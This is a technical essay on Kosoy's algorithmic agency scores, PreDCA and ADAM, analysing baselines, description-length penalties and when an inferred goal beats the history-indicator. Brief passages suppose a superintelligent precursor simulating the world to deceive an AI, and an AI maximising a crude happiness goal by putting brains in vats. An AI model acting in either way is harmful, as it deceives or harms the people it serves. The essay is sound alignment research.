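For a fixed goal U, a policy drawn at random from ξ has probability at most 2^−t of getting a g of at least t bits. In a finite game, the policies that reach t bits are those with tail mass at most 2^−t, and they form a group at the top when all policies are ranked from best to worst on U. The tail mass of the worst policy in the group counts every policy that does at least as well, so it equals the probability of the whole group, which is therefore at most 2^−t. In the two-round lamp game, the policies with at least 3 bits for the match count are the 80 that do as well as the slip policy. They make up 5/64 of the baseline, which is below 2^−3 = 8/64.

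An observer who looks for a goal after seeing the behaviour is testing many goals. If someone draws a policy at random and then checks it against a million goals, it may well score 20 bits on one of them by luck, since the probability for each goal is up to about one in a million.

Now require a net score of at least s. For a given U, this means that g has to be at least s + K(U), which has probability at most

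2^−(s + K(U)) = 2^−s · 2^−K(U).

The probability that a random policy reaches net score s on at least one goal is at most the sum of its probabilities of reaching s on each goal. The terms 2^−K(U) add up to at most 1 by the Kraft inequality, so the sum of the probabilities is at most 2^−s. A random policy therefore reaches a net score of 10 on at least one goal with probability at most 1/1,024, and a net score of 20 with probability at most about one in a million. The bound holds for every baseline, even though the observer may choose the goal to fit the policy.

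Statisticians who test many hypotheses at once make the same correction by demanding stronger evidence for each. The simplest version, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate equally among the hypotheses. Here, each goal U gets a share of 2^−K(U), so a simple goal needs less evidence than a complicated one.

A smaller penalty would not give this protection. In the ten-round game with a uniform baseline, a policy made of coin tosses gets 2,046 bits for its own history-indicator utility, which takes about as many bits to describe. Subtracting all of K(U) leaves a net score of about zero, but subtracting only half would leave about 1,000. A larger penalty, such as 2K(U), would be safe but would reject more goals that agents really have.

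Any function w(U) can replace the description length K(U) as the penalty if the weights 2^−w(U) add up to at most 1. One example is the length of each goal when written in a particular programming language with a prefix code. The advantage of K(U) is that it exceeds any such computable penalty by at most a constant, which depends on the penalty and the machine but not on the goal.

The calculation assumes a fixed environment or prior. If the observer may also fit the prior to the behaviour, as in the 2020 definition, the search is over pairs of goals and priors, so the penalty has to cover both. Subtracting the description length of the prior would have penalized the red-light prior in the previous section by about 2,000 bits instead of 12. Kosoy's 2023 measure, ADAM, penalizes the description length of the prior.

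With a fixed environment and a simplicity baseline, the bound also supports a version of Kosoy's 2020 conjecture that chance is unlikely to produce intelligence. Suppose a random procedure takes c bits to describe and produces a particular policy with probability p. In a finite game, the baseline gives that policy a probability of at least about 2^−c · p, because one way to describe the policy is to describe the procedure and then specify which result occurred. The procedure can therefore make a high net score at most about 2^c times as likely as the baseline does. Its policies reach net score s with probability at most about 2^(c − s), and their average net score is at most c plus a constant.

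The bound implies that the baseline would rarely produce a policy with a high net score, but not that such a policy is an agent in the ordinary sense. Under the uniform baseline, the policy that always presses left in the ten-round game gets 2,046 bits for the goal of pressing left as often as possible, the same number the copying policy gets for the match count. Kosoy and Appel suggested a simplicity baseline, under which simple policies are common and get low scores.

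### What the score was for

In PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), an AI works out who created it and what that person wants, then helps. Nobody gives the AI a written goal or rewards, so it has to find a human in its model of the world and infer the human's utility function from their policy.

The first step is to determine which programs the universe is running. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* provides a framework in which hypotheses describe both the physical world and the outputs of programs. Roughly, a program is running if the world would look different had the program's output been different. If a robot turns left when a program outputs 0 and right when it outputs 1, the robot's movements show that the program is running.

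Most running programs are not agents, so the AI uses the score to identify those that are. A program counts as an agent to the extent that some utility function gives it a high net score, and the AI takes the function with the highest net score to be the program's goal. The AI then looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing by acting differently. These might include the person who switched it on and that person's cat, which could have chewed through the power cable. To distinguish the user from the other precursors, Kosoy proposed several tests, including how closely an agent's actions and the AI's observations affect each other. The size of g could also help, because a precursor with far more than human agency might be a superintelligence that has set up a simulation to deceive the AI. The AI should discard hypotheses that contain such a precursor.

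The method does not require people to be perfect maximisers, since g can be finite. Kosoy suspected that a finite g leaves the utility function somewhat ambiguous, and that one could resolve this arbitrarily or by a cautious rule. The AI infers the user's goal from the user as they were before the AI began to influence them, so it gains nothing by changing what the user wants.

Her 2023 research plan, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation, and a later note renamed it Computational Superimitation. The protocol describes an AI that pursues the user's goals significantly better than the user does. For each hypothesis about the universe, the AI identifies all agents and looks for the user among them. It discards the hypothesis if it finds no user or more than one, and otherwise infers the user's utility function. It then chooses the policy with the highest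 expected utility across the remaining hypotheses. The protocol now uses ADAM to decide which computations are agents.

In Kosoy and Appel's framework for the physical setting, running more computations can never make an outcome worse, so a selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst possible outcome and an extra copy of itself as a benefit. Kosoy and Appel noted that people seem to have preferences that break this rule, since we can imagine worlds that are worse than nothing. If so, the right goal for a person might not be among the candidates. In a later review of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy called this the strongest objection to the framework. A note added to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* reports a solution that seems satisfactory.

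Unlike the 2020 definition, the framework does not allow a perfectly goal-directed agent. Kosoy and Appel observed that g cannot be infinite, and that it is undefined for an uncomputable agent such as AIXI because the formula uses the agent's source code. But they expected arbitrarily high finite values to be possible once the theory covers unlimited time. A program could obtain its own source code and search by brute force for a policy within any chosen distance of the best.

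### Computing the score

No program can compute the net score in general, because no program can compute K(U) for every U. A search can find shorter and shorter programs for a goal, but it can't show that no shorter one exists, because some untested programs may run for a very long time before they produce anything. Each program it finds gives an upper limit on K(U) and, if g is known, a lower limit on the net score. A simplicity baseline is uncomputable for a similar reason.

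Kosoy answers in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* that the protocol is a specification of what the AI should optimise, not the algorithm it would run. She hopes that a feasible algorithm can approximate this specification, but says the algorithm's details are currently unknown.

Even with a computable baseline and a fixed goal, measuring a high g by sampling takes many draws. The direct method is to draw random policies and count how many do at least as well as the observed one. The first success takes 2^g draws on average, which is 64 if g is 6 bits and about a million if g is 20 bits. For the copying policy in ten rounds, it would take 2^2,046 draws. We know its g only because the game is simple enough to count the successful policies on paper.

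If a million draws produce no success, the tail mass is below about three in a million with 95% confidence, so g is probably at least 18 bits. But g could still be 20 or 2,000, and ranking two complicated goals may depend on the difference. Sampling in stages can reduce the number of draws. One first estimates the fraction of random policies that reach a modest level, then the fraction of those that reach a higher one, and multiplies the two. Each stage needs a way to draw random policies from among those that already do well, and for a hard goal, finding such policies takes most of the effort.

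## The goal of behaving exactly as observed, under two baselines

The net score depends on the baseline ξ, because ξ determines how often a random policy does as well as the observed one. *PreDCA*, a 2022 post that explains Kosoy's alignment plan of the same name, describes ξ only as the set of policies an agent could hypothetically implement, without saying how probable each one is. A commenter asked about this and pointed out that a uniform baseline, which gives every sequence of actions the same probability, could make the history-indicator utility a candidate again.

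That would ruin the plan. As *PreDCA* notes, infinitely many programs could have produced a person's behaviour, so the AI has to pick the program and utility function with the highest net score. If that function were the person's indicator, the AI would want the person to act exactly as they already do, and would have no reason to help them with anything else.

### What one more action adds to the score

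The reader argued that if a person takes more actions than there are bits in a description of their brain, the score will identify their goal as acting exactly as that brain would. Suppose the description is b bits long and the person takes n actions, each from N options. Only one of the Nⁿ possible sequences satisfies the indicator, so g is n · log₂ N, the highest value any goal can have. Subtracting the description length leaves a net score of n · log₂ N − b, apart from a few bits for the wrapper. This is positive once n · log₂ N exceeds b, and each further action adds another log₂ N bits.

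The problem can arise much sooner than the reader's condition suggests. A policy in Kosoy's formula gives an action for every history, so it satisfies the indicator fully only if it agrees with the person in every situation they might have met. Suppose a brain takes 10¹⁵ bits to describe, and at each step the person sees one of two things and does one of two things. The person would need 10¹⁵ steps to perform 10¹⁵ actions, but the number of histories their policy can reach roughly doubles with each step and passes 10¹⁵ after 49 steps.

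Another commenter agreed with the objection but doubted that it needed the assumption about the brain. If the indicator lists the person's actions one by one, the commenter argued, each further action adds one symbol to the program, so K(U) rises by 1, while the tail mass shrinks by a factor of N. Each action would then multiply the posterior by N/2, so the posterior would grow without limit whenever N is greater than 2.

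This argument mixes two units. K(U) is measured in bits, and a symbol with N possible values takes log₂ N bits, or 2 bits if there are four options. Each action on the list therefore raises both K(U) and g by log₂ N, so the posterior does not change. By the commenter's count, every sequence of 20 actions from four options would have a net score of 40 − 20 = 20 bits for its own indicator. But by the bound on lucky scores from the previous section, a random policy reaches 20 bits on any goal with probability at most about one in a million, so not every sequence can have that score.

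The assumption about the brain is therefore necessary. A sequence without any pattern has no description much shorter than the full list, so its indicator has a net score of about zero. If the sequence follows a rule, such as the very long one a brain implements, the program needs to contain only that rule. Further actions add nothing to K(U), provided the machine is already given the number of actions, but each adds log₂ N bits to g, so the net score grows without limit as the horizon gets longer.

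### Twenty moves to a corner

Suppose a walker makes 20 moves, each one step north, south, east or west, and ends 10 steps east and 10 north of the start. The walker sees nothing on the way, so a policy is a sequence of 20 moves, and there are 4²⁰ = 2⁴⁰ of them. The natural goal to attribute to the walker is reaching that point, with a utility of 1 for ending there and 0 for anywhere else.

A sequence reaches the corner only if it contains 10 moves east and 10 moves north, in any order. There are 184,756 such sequences, or about 2^17.5, so about one random sequence in six million succeeds. The corner goal therefore has a g of 40 − 17.5 = 22.5 bits. If its description takes 12 bits, its net score is 10.5.

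Now suppose the walker went 10 steps east and then 10 steps north. Only one sequence does this, so the indicator of this path has a g of 40 bits. The path is regular, so its description is short. If the description takes 14 bits, the indicator's net score is 26 bits, which is 15.5 bits more than the corner goal's and makes the indicator about 46,000 times as probable in the posterior.

The indicator scores higher because a few extra words can single out a regular path. "Reach the corner, and make the first move east" excludes exactly half of the successful paths, so it adds 1 bit to g. If the addition also takes 1 bit to state, the score stays the same. "Reach the corner, and make all the eastward moves first" excludes every successful path but one. This adds 17.5 bits to g, and in the example it takes only 2 more bits to state.

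A longer walk favors the wrong explanation even more strongly, although more observation would normally help an observer find the right one. Suppose the walker makes 200 moves, 100 east and then 100 north, and both descriptions refer to halves of the walk, so they stay at 12 and 14 bits. The g of the corner goal rises to about 204 bits and that of the indicator to 400. The indicator's lead grows from 15.5 bits to about 194.

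Most paths to the corner have no such pattern. One way to describe an irregular path is to state the corner goal and then give the path's number in an alphabetical list of the 184,756 paths that reach the corner. This takes 12 + 17.5 = 29.5 bits, and for most paths no description is much shorter. The indicator of an irregular path therefore has a net score of 40 − 29.5 = 10.5, the same as the corner goal, because its g and its description length are both 17.5 bits greater.

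The same construction works for any goal U and any observed sequence. Rank all 2⁴⁰ sequences from best to worst on U, with ties in alphabetical order. The position of the observed sequence in this ranking is at most the number of sequences that do at least as well, which is 2^(40 − g). U and the position together describe the sequence, so a description of K(U) + 40 − g bits is enough, plus a few bits for the wrapper and for the length of the position number. The indicator has a g of 40, so apart from those few bits its net score is at least

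40 − (K(U) + 40 − g) = g − K(U).

The right-hand side is the net score of U. With a uniform baseline and a known environment, no goal can score more than a few bits above the indicator, however natural the goal is.

### What the uniform baseline measures

No goal clearly beats the indicator, so the best net score the walker's path can get on any goal is about the indicator's own, 40 − K(π). A plain list of the 20 moves takes 40 bits, so the best net score measures how compressible the behaviour is, meaning how many bits its shortest description saves over that list.

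Compressible behaviour need not have a purpose. A walker who goes east 20 times gets 32 bits if "always east" takes 8 bits to describe, more than a walker who reaches the corner by either kind of path. If a walker's moves follow the binary digits of π, two digits per move, then 1,000 moves have a g of 2,000 bits. A program of perhaps 300 bits can compute the digits, so the goal of following them has a net score of 1,700 bits. The always-left policy in the lamp game also scores high, but a machine that follows it may do nothing to protect the button, and may not look for the button if someone moves it.

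An object that does nothing also gets a high score. According to *PreDCA*, the penalty on complex utility functions is partly meant to stop an observer from concluding that a table is very good at being exactly the table it is, since a complete description of the table would be extremely long. But the score compares policies, and the table's policy is as simple as possible. If the baseline is uniform and doing nothing is one of four options at each step, a table that does nothing for 1,000 steps has a g of 2,000 bits for the goal of doing nothing. That goal takes only a few bits to state, so the penalty on K(U) can't prevent the high score.

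### A baseline that favours simple policies

The commenter who agreed with the objection also proposed a remedy, the simplicity baseline that *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* had already suggested.

Under a simplicity baseline, a random policy is the output of a program drawn from a prefix code, where each program of ℓ bits has probability 2^−ℓ. If the program does not output a policy, it is discarded and another is drawn. The probability of a policy π is therefore the sum of 2^−ℓ over all programs that output π, multiplied by a constant that makes up for the discarded draws.

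The shortest program for π has K(π) bits and contributes 2^−K(π) to this sum. The tail mass of π's indicator is therefore at least about 2^−K(π), so the indicator's g is at most about K(π). Describing the indicator also takes about K(π) bits, so its net score can't exceed zero by more than a constant.

It can't fall far below zero either. By the coding theorem, a standard result about description length, the combined weight of all programs for an object is at most a constant times the weight of the shortest one. So if many long programs together give a policy a high probability, a short program for it must also exist. For example, if 1,024 programs of 24 bits each output the same path, their combined weight is 2^−14, so a program of about 14 bits, plus a constant, must also output that path.

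The proof constructs the shorter program. A procedure runs all programs in parallel and, for each policy, keeps a running total of the weights of the programs that have output it so far. Each time a policy's total passes a power of 1/2, say 2^-k, the procedure reserves a code word of about k bits for that policy. If the lengths are chosen suitably, the reserved words have a total weight of at most 1, so a prefix code with those lengths exists by the converse of the Kraft inequality. A fixed program can decode any code word by repeating the procedure. The description length of a policy is therefore at most the length of its shortest code word plus a constant.

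Under a simplicity baseline, the indicator has a net score of about K(π) − K(π) = 0, whether the behaviour is a regular path, an irregular path or a person's. If describing a person's brain takes 10¹⁵ bits, the indicator of their behaviour has a g of at most about 10¹⁵ bits, however many situations the person might meet, and subtracting the length of the description brings the net score to about zero.

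The calculation assumes a finite horizon. *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* makes the same assumption and also limits the actions and observations to finite sets. A policy is then a finite table, which a program can print before it stops, so the procedure in the proof can check whether two programs have printed the same table. With an infinite horizon the table never ends, and two programs that agree on the first million actions may differ on the next one. The procedure can never confirm that it should add their weights together, so the proof fails.

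An infinite horizon also causes a problem for the indicator itself. No program can confirm that an endless history agrees with π throughout, because the first deviation may still be to come. A uniform baseline does not avoid the difficulty. It gives each endless sequence a probability of zero, so each would have an infinite g for its own indicator.

### The walk under a simplicity baseline

If the walker's regular path takes 14 bits to describe, as its indicator does, a random draw now produces it about once in 16,000 tries instead of once in a trillion. So the indicator's g falls from 40 bits to 14, and its net score from 26 to 0.

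The corner goal also loses credit. The regular path reaches the corner, so the goal's tail mass is at least 2^−14, its g is at most 14 bits, and its net score is at most 2. The irregular paths lower the score further. Each has a probability of about 2^−29.5, but there are nearly 2^17.5 of them, so together they add about 2^−12 to the tail mass. This alone limits g to 12 bits and the net score to zero.

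If the walker took an irregular path to the corner instead, the corner goal's score would be the same, because all paths to the corner satisfy that goal equally well. For the indicator of the irregular path, g and the description length would both be 29.5 bits. The table also includes the constant utility, with an assumed description length of 5 bits.

| Goal | Description | Net score, uniform baseline | Net score, simplicity baseline |
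|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the corner | 12 bits | 10.5 | about 0, at most 2 |
| Indicator of the regular path | 14 bits | 26 | 0 |
| Indicator of an irregular path | 29.5 bits | 10.5 | 0 |
| Constant | 5 bits | −5 | −5 |

Differences of a few bits mean little because they depend on the choice of universal machine. A simplicity baseline is especially sensitive to this choice, since the shortest programs have the largest weights. But the simplicity baseline improves on the uniform one whichever machine is used. In the walk of 200 moves, the indicator led by about 194 bits under the uniform baseline, and this lead would grow with the length of the walk. With a simplicity baseline, the indicator stays within a constant of zero on any machine, however long the walk is.

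In the walk, the corner goal's tail mass is never as small as that of an irregular path's indicator, even under the simplicity baseline, because the 14-bit path reaches the corner as well as any other path does. The commenter had expected a much simpler goal to have almost as small a tail mass as the indicator under this baseline, arguing that the only policies that do better on the simpler goal are too complex to have much weight. But whether simple policies can do well depends on the goal and the environment, not on the baseline.

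For the same reason, the simplicity baseline lowers the score of some behaviour that looks purposeful. In the ten-round lamp game with a uniform baseline, the copying policy had a net score of 1,746 bits for the match count. If the copying policy takes about 300 bits to describe, as the match count does, the simplicity baseline limits its g to about 300 bits and its net score to about zero. The always-left policy also loses its high score. Yudkowsky's remark about the coin that always lands heads applies to the copying policy too, because "it presses the lit side" is about as short as "it wants to match the lamp".

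### A penalty that cancels the gain

The claim that the score penalises the goal of behaving exactly as observed is therefore only partly right. The indicator always remains a candidate. With a simplicity baseline, its description length cancels its g, so its net score is about zero and it ranks below only those goals that score clearly above zero.

If no goal scores well above zero, the ranking among them is weak evidence of what the program wants. In Kosoy's plan this does limited harm, because the AI also uses the net score to decide which programs are agents. A table gets about zero for the goal of doing nothing, so the AI has no reason to treat it as an agent. For a person, the indicator's net score is also about zero, so the AI can recognise the person as an agent only if some other goal scores clearly above zero.

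## When the intended goal wins

A single inequality determines when the intended goal scores higher than the history-indicator utility, and it shows that the margin often can't be large.

### The condition

Let T be the tail mass of the observed policy π on the intended goal U. Let B be the baseline mass of the observed behaviour, meaning the probability that a random policy acts as π does at every history π can reach. The two net scores are

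intended goal: −log₂ T − K(U)

indicator: −log₂ B − K(π).

The second line uses K(π) for the description length of the indicator, since the two differ by at most a constant. Now let L = log₂(T/B). Subtracting one line from the other shows that the intended goal scores higher when

K(U) + L < K(π).

Every policy that behaves like π also does as well as π on U, so T is at least B and L is never negative. L measures how much of the behaviour the goal leaves undetermined. A random policy that does at least as well as π on U behaves like π with probability B/T, or 2^−L, so it takes about L more bits to single out π's behaviour. The intended goal wins if its description is more than L bits shorter than the behaviour's.

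Suppose an agent has one attempt to open a safe with a six-digit combination. It enters six digits and then turns one of four handles, any of which works. The agent has no clue to the combination, but it enters the right one and turns the third handle. There are 4,000,000 policies, and four of them open the safe, so under a uniform baseline "the safe opens" has a g of 19.9 bits. The goal doesn't specify which handle to turn, so L is 2 bits. If the goal takes 12 bits to describe and the combination has no pattern, the left-hand side is 14 bits and the right-hand side is 21.9. The goal's net score is 7.9 bits, and the indicator's is zero.

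For the walker's regular path to the corner, the left-hand side was 29.5 bits and the right-hand side only 14, so the indicator won.

A goal can beat the indicator without beating every rival. For example, "the safe opens and the agent turns the third handle" ties with "the safe opens" if the added condition takes 2 bits to state, just as specifying the first move made no difference in the walk.

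Under a simplicity baseline, B is about 2^−K(π), so the indicator's net score is about zero and the condition becomes g(π|U) > K(U). This fails if any policy with a shorter description than the goal does as well as π. For example, if a 250-bit policy does as well on a 300-bit goal, the tail mass is at least about 2^−250, so g is at most about 250 and the net score is at most about −50. Even when no such policy exists, the condition can fail by a few bits, because many policies with longer descriptions can together have more weight than 2^−K(U), as the irregular paths to the corner did.

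### The limit set by short searches

The agent at the safe has its lead because it knows the combination, which the goal doesn't include. If the combination were written on the door, "enter the number on the door" would be a policy about as short as the goal, and the lead would disappear under either baseline. The lead also disappears whenever a short program can compute what to do.

This is the search program that caused problems for Kosoy's early attempts at a definition. In a finite game where all utilities and probabilities are exact fractions, it can output the best policy for U. Its length is K(U) + K(E) + c, where E is the environment and c is the length of the search routine.

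The best policy does at least as well as π. Under a simplicity baseline, the tail mass of π on U is therefore at least 2^−(K(U) + K(E) + c), which gives

g(π|U) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + c.

Subtracting K(U) leaves a net score of at most K(E) + c, where K(E) is the description length of the environment. The indicator's net score is within a constant of zero, so no goal outscores it by more than about K(E).

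In the lamp game, K(E) is only a few bits even with a thousand rounds, which is why the match count scored about zero under this baseline. The safe's environment includes the 20-bit combination, so its limit is above 20 bits, high enough to allow the lead of 7.9.

A uniform baseline has a matching limit, but the proof is different, because a short program doesn't give a policy any extra weight there. Let v be the expected utility that π achieves on U. A program that contains U, E and v can list all policies that reach at least v. A fraction 2^−L of them behave like π, so a code that gives more common behaviours shorter words can single out π's behaviour with about L further bits. Therefore

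K(π) ≤ K(U) + K(E) + K(v) + L + c.

The intended goal leads the indicator by K(π) − K(U) − L, which is at most K(E) + K(v) + c. The achieved value v usually takes few bits to state. In the ten-round lamp game, the expected match count is a multiple of 1/1,024 between 0 and 10, so 14 bits are enough to pick one of the 10,241 possible values. The simplicity baseline doesn't need the K(v) term because the best policy reaches v whatever v is.

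Under both baselines, then, a large lead requires behaviour that depends on facts about the world that no short procedure could derive from the agent's goal and observations. A person's surroundings may well contain many such facts. But the limit also applies to an agent that is only good at solving hard problems in a simple world. A strong chess program is an example, because the rules of chess are short, and so is the instruction to search all possible games for the best move, even though no computer could finish the search.

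### Charging for the search

One way around the limit is to penalize computation as well as description length, as Kosoy's 2020 definition did with its complexity measure C. Each program in the baseline then has weight 2^−C, and the penalty on a goal U is C(U) instead of K(U). The bound on lucky scores still holds because C is never smaller than the description length, so the weights 2^−C(U) add up to at most 1.

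Suppose an agent has to output one number below 2²⁸ (268,435,456), and it outputs 193,707,721. This is a factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1, which is the product of two primes:

2⁶⁷ − 1 = 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287.

The second prime is far above 2²⁸, so 193,707,721 is the only nontrivial factor (one other than 1 and the number itself) the agent could have given. We assume that "output a nontrivial factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1" takes 15 bits to describe, and we ignore small constants and the time for a single division.

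If running time doesn't count, "try every number until one divides 2⁶⁷ − 1" also describes the output in 15 bits. Under a simplicity baseline, g is therefore 15 bits, and subtracting the goal's 15 bits leaves zero.

Each doubling of the running time now adds one bit. Trial division starting from 2 needs about 194 million divisions, or 2^27.5, so the search takes 15 + 27.5 = 42.5 bits. Every prime factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 is one more than a multiple of 134, which narrows the search to about 1.4 million candidates, or 2^20.5, but it still takes at least 35.5 bits. Storing the number takes only 28. Faster factoring methods exist, but their programs are longer, and the example assumes that none of them brings the total below 28. The output therefore takes 28 bits, so g is 28.

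| Description of the goal | Net score, time free | Net score, time charged |
|---|---|---|
| A nontrivial factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 | 15 − 15 = 0 | 28 − 15 = 13 |
| The number 193,707,721 | 15 − 15 = 0 | 28 − 28 = 0 |

Both descriptions in the table reward the same single output, so they describe the same utility function. The score uses the shorter description, so this function gets 13 bits. In this example the charge raises the goal's score above zero but doesn't separate the goal from the indicator.

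Separating them requires a problem with many solutions. In the earlier lock example, each lock had one 200-bit key, and checking a key took about 1,000 steps, or 2¹⁰. Suppose about 2²⁰ different keys open each lock, and the agent tries keys in numerical order until one works. It needs about 2¹⁸⁰ attempts, or 2¹⁹⁰ steps. If the search takes 100 bits to state, the policy comes to 290 bits, 100 for the statement and 190 for the running time. The goal "the lock is open" comes to about 110 bits. If no policy with a lower total can open the locks, g is about 290 and the goal's net score is about 180.

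The indicator rewards the agent only for entering the first key that works. Checking that a key is the first requires confirming that no earlier key opens the lock, which, as far as anyone knows, means repeating the search. The indicator therefore has a penalty of about 290 bits and a net score of about zero. The intended goal scores 180 bits higher, which is the logarithm of the number of attempts.

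More generally, if the search for the best policy takes t steps, the limit on the lead rises from K(E) to about K(E) + log₂ t. The lead also depends on the weight given to time, measured in bits per doubling of running time. In the factoring example, at a quarter of a bit per doubling, trial division takes only 15 + 27.5/4, or about 22 bits. This is less than storing the number takes, and the goal's score drops from 13 bits to about 7. An observer who wants a definite ranking has to choose this weight, and behaviour alone doesn't determine it.

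The other way to avoid the limit is to use an uncomputable prior, as Kosoy's unbounded version of 2020 does, because K(E) is then infinite. This doesn't guarantee a large lead for any particular agent, since a short program may still come very close to the best policy. Someone later raised this objection against Kosoy's 2023 measure.

### Agents that do only moderately well

A policy at the 90th percentile of the baseline has a g of only 3.3 bits, so any goal with a longer description gets a negative net score. Even a policy in the top billionth has a g of only 30 bits. A 300-bit goal avoids a negative net score only if the policy is in the top 2^−300 of the baseline.

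A small advantage is enough to meet this requirement if the agent has many chances to show it. Suppose the agent takes a quiz of yes-or-no questions whose answer key was made by tossing a coin. A green light marks each right answer, but the lights come on only at the end. A policy is then a list of answers, and the natural goal is to get as many green lights as possible. If the agent gets 60% of 100 questions right, about one random list in 35 does at least as well, so g is about 5 bits. At the same accuracy, g is about 33 bits with 1,000 questions and about 296 with 10,000. A 300-bit goal therefore needs a little over 10,000 questions.

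These figures don't depend much on the baseline. If the key is set by coin tosses, every list of answers, including "yes to everything", has the same chance of being at least 60% right. The tail mass averaged over all keys is therefore the same for any baseline chosen before the key as it is for the uniform baseline. The environment has to contain the whole key, so the limit of K(E) is high enough.

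If an agent does badly at a complicated goal and has few chances to show what it is doing, its score for that goal stays below zero. A shorter goal that fits the behaviour less well may then score higher. Kosoy raises a related problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. Presumably an observer can infer the goal almost perfectly only when agency is very high, but such an agent is already close to optimal, so nobody could do much better on its behalf. When agency is finite, errors in the inferred goal may cancel out what an AI gains by pursuing that goal more effectively.

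Kosoy's answer is to give the AI an advantage that the original agent doesn't have. This could be a wider range of actions or observations, but she finds that somewhat disappointing because the AI should also be better at thinking. She prefers to give it hardware that can run computations faster than the original agent can, or run some that the agent can't run at all. She described this case in 2020, where an agent is held back only by its computing power. It is an open question how accurate the inference would be in that case.

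### Mistakes that follow a rule

It is also hard to distinguish what an agent wants from the mistakes it regularly makes. Suppose someone takes the quiz with 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. All 100 mistakes are on questions that contain the word "not", which the person overlooks. Most observers would say this person wants to answer correctly and has a bad reading habit.

The fraction of answer lists with at least 900 right answers is about 2^−535, so the natural goal has a g of 535 bits. A rival goal is to be right on questions without "not" and wrong on questions with it. The person's answers achieve this goal perfectly, and only one list in 2^1,000 does, so the rival's g is 1,000 bits. If the exception takes 20 bits to state, the rival's net score is higher by 1,000 − 20 − 535 = 445 bits. Under this score, then, the reading habit counts as part of what the person wants.

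If the 100 mistakes had no pattern, a goal that included them would have to list them. The list would take about 465 bits, exactly what the goal would gain in g, so the two goals would tie. A goal that includes the mistakes therefore scores better whenever a rule describes them in fewer bits than a list.

The hope behind PreDCA is that the right mathematical definition of preferences will remove unwanted details from what the AI infers. *A short critique of Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA* suggests that human biases may be too numerous and too systematic for even a very capable framework to separate widely shared values from a civilisation's quirks. The quiz result supports this doubt, because the more systematic a bias is, the easier it is to include in a goal.

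More observation helps if it includes situations where the person finds out about the mistake. Suppose a teacher sometimes points to the word "not" after the person answers and allows a second answer, and the person then corrects the mistake. The person now does worse on the rival goal, which rewards leaving the answer wrong. A longer rival could include an exception for corrected answers, but describing the exception adds to K(U). Whether the natural goal wins depends on how many such exceptions the rival needs.

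People don't always agree on what counts as a correction. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Slovic and Tversky on the Allais paradox, a set of choices between gambles in which many people's preferences are inconsistent with maximizing expected utility. Participants disagreed about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing arguments. An observer who counts a change of mind as correcting a mistake has already decided what rationality is.

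Armstrong and Mindermann also consider treating biases as the best an agent can do when thinking takes effort, an idea close to penalizing computation. They expect this to be extremely difficult in practice, and they reject its assumption that human goals are roughly the same as evolution's. Penalizing computation wouldn't decide between the goals in the quiz either. It can raise g for a goal that is hard to achieve, but it raises g at least as much for the rival goal if achieving that goal takes the same knowledge and effort.

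### The crude-happiness objection

In 2022, a commenter on *PreDCA* raised an objection that applies even if the intended goal easily beats the indicator. Let U₁ be human happiness as measured by certain chemical states in the brain, and let U₂ be the happiness people would value if they were much smarter. Putting everyone's brain in a vat to make it feel happy would be good for U₁ but not for U₂. The average person's behaviour probably contributes more to human happiness than most other policies would, and does about equally well on U₁ and U₂. U₁ is also probably easier to describe and, if so, the crude goal is more probable.

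The argument is correct if its assumptions hold. The considered goal scores higher only when

g(π|U₂) − g(π|U₁) > K(U₂) − K(U₁).

Suppose the crude goal U₁ takes 1,000 bits to specify and the intended goal U₂ takes 1,400. If the person does equally well on both, the posterior favours U₁ by a factor of 2⁴⁰⁰, and an AI that maximised U₁ might choose the vats. The posterior favours U₂ only if the person's success on U₂ is more than 2⁴⁰⁰ times as rare among random policies as their success on U₁.

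But "about equally well" is a strong assumption, because people often give up pleasant feelings for other things. Suppose the person could take a harmless drug that produces the relevant chemical states, but usually refuses it. If the policy "take the drug whenever possible" has a 200-bit description and does better on U₁ than the person, then g(π|U₁) is at most about 200 bits under a simplicity baseline, and the crude goal's net score is at most about −800. In general, a short policy that does better on a goal than the observed behaviour is strong evidence against that goal.

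This evidence exists only if the environment might offer the choice. A policy specifies what the person would do at every possible history, so a refusal counts even if nobody ever makes the offer, but only in proportion to the offer's probability. The average person has no way to put everyone's brain in a vat. If an offer to do so has a probability of one in a billion, refusing it changes the person's expected utility on U₁ by at most a billionth of the range. A simple policy that always accepts the offer then does better than the person only if it also matches what the person achieves in ordinary life.

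An observer can also patch the crude goal. "The same chemical states, unless a drug causes them" fits the refusals and may still be much shorter than U₂. Each patch lengthens the crude goal, and enough of them make it as long as the considered one. But a refusal requires a patch only if it occurs in a situation probable enough to matter. An AI far more capable than its user could create situations that were practically impossible for the user, and there the patched goal and the considered one may lead to opposite actions.

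The score can therefore rule out a crude goal when the person knowingly sacrifices it in situations that are reasonably likely. If two goals rank the relevant policies the same way, the score can differ only by their length, which favors the shorter one. What people would value if they were smarter affects the score only through what their present policy would do after long reflection or a good argument, and only to the extent that the environment makes such histories likely.

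## The 2023 measure and the attempt to recover a unique goal

An observer often knows neither what an agent wants nor what it expects. Someone who carries an umbrella under a clear sky may expect rain and want to stay dry, or may expect sunshine and like carrying umbrellas. The 2022 score takes the environment or the prior as given and fits only the goal. Kosoy's 2023 measure, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM), fits the goal and the expectations together and penalizes both.

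Kosoy proposed ADAM in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* as a way to find out which systems are agents, and what kind of agents they are, without assuming a goal beforehand. She intended it for learning people's values and for studying how agents arise by accident, for instance through evolution. The Legg–Hutter measure suits neither use, because it depends heavily on the choice of universal machine and assumes that the goal is a reward the agent observes.

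### Fitting a goal and a prior together

The definition is

ADAM(π) = sup [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ].

The minimum is over all policies π′ that do at least as well as π on U, with expected utilities taken under a prior ζ_M. The supremum (sup), which equals the maximum when one exists, is over all universal machines M and all computable utility functions U with values between 0 and 1.

Each universal machine M has its own Solomonoff prior ζ_M, which favours environments with short programs on M. Searching over machines therefore means searching over what the agent might expect. The description lengths K are all relative to a separate, fixed machine M₀.

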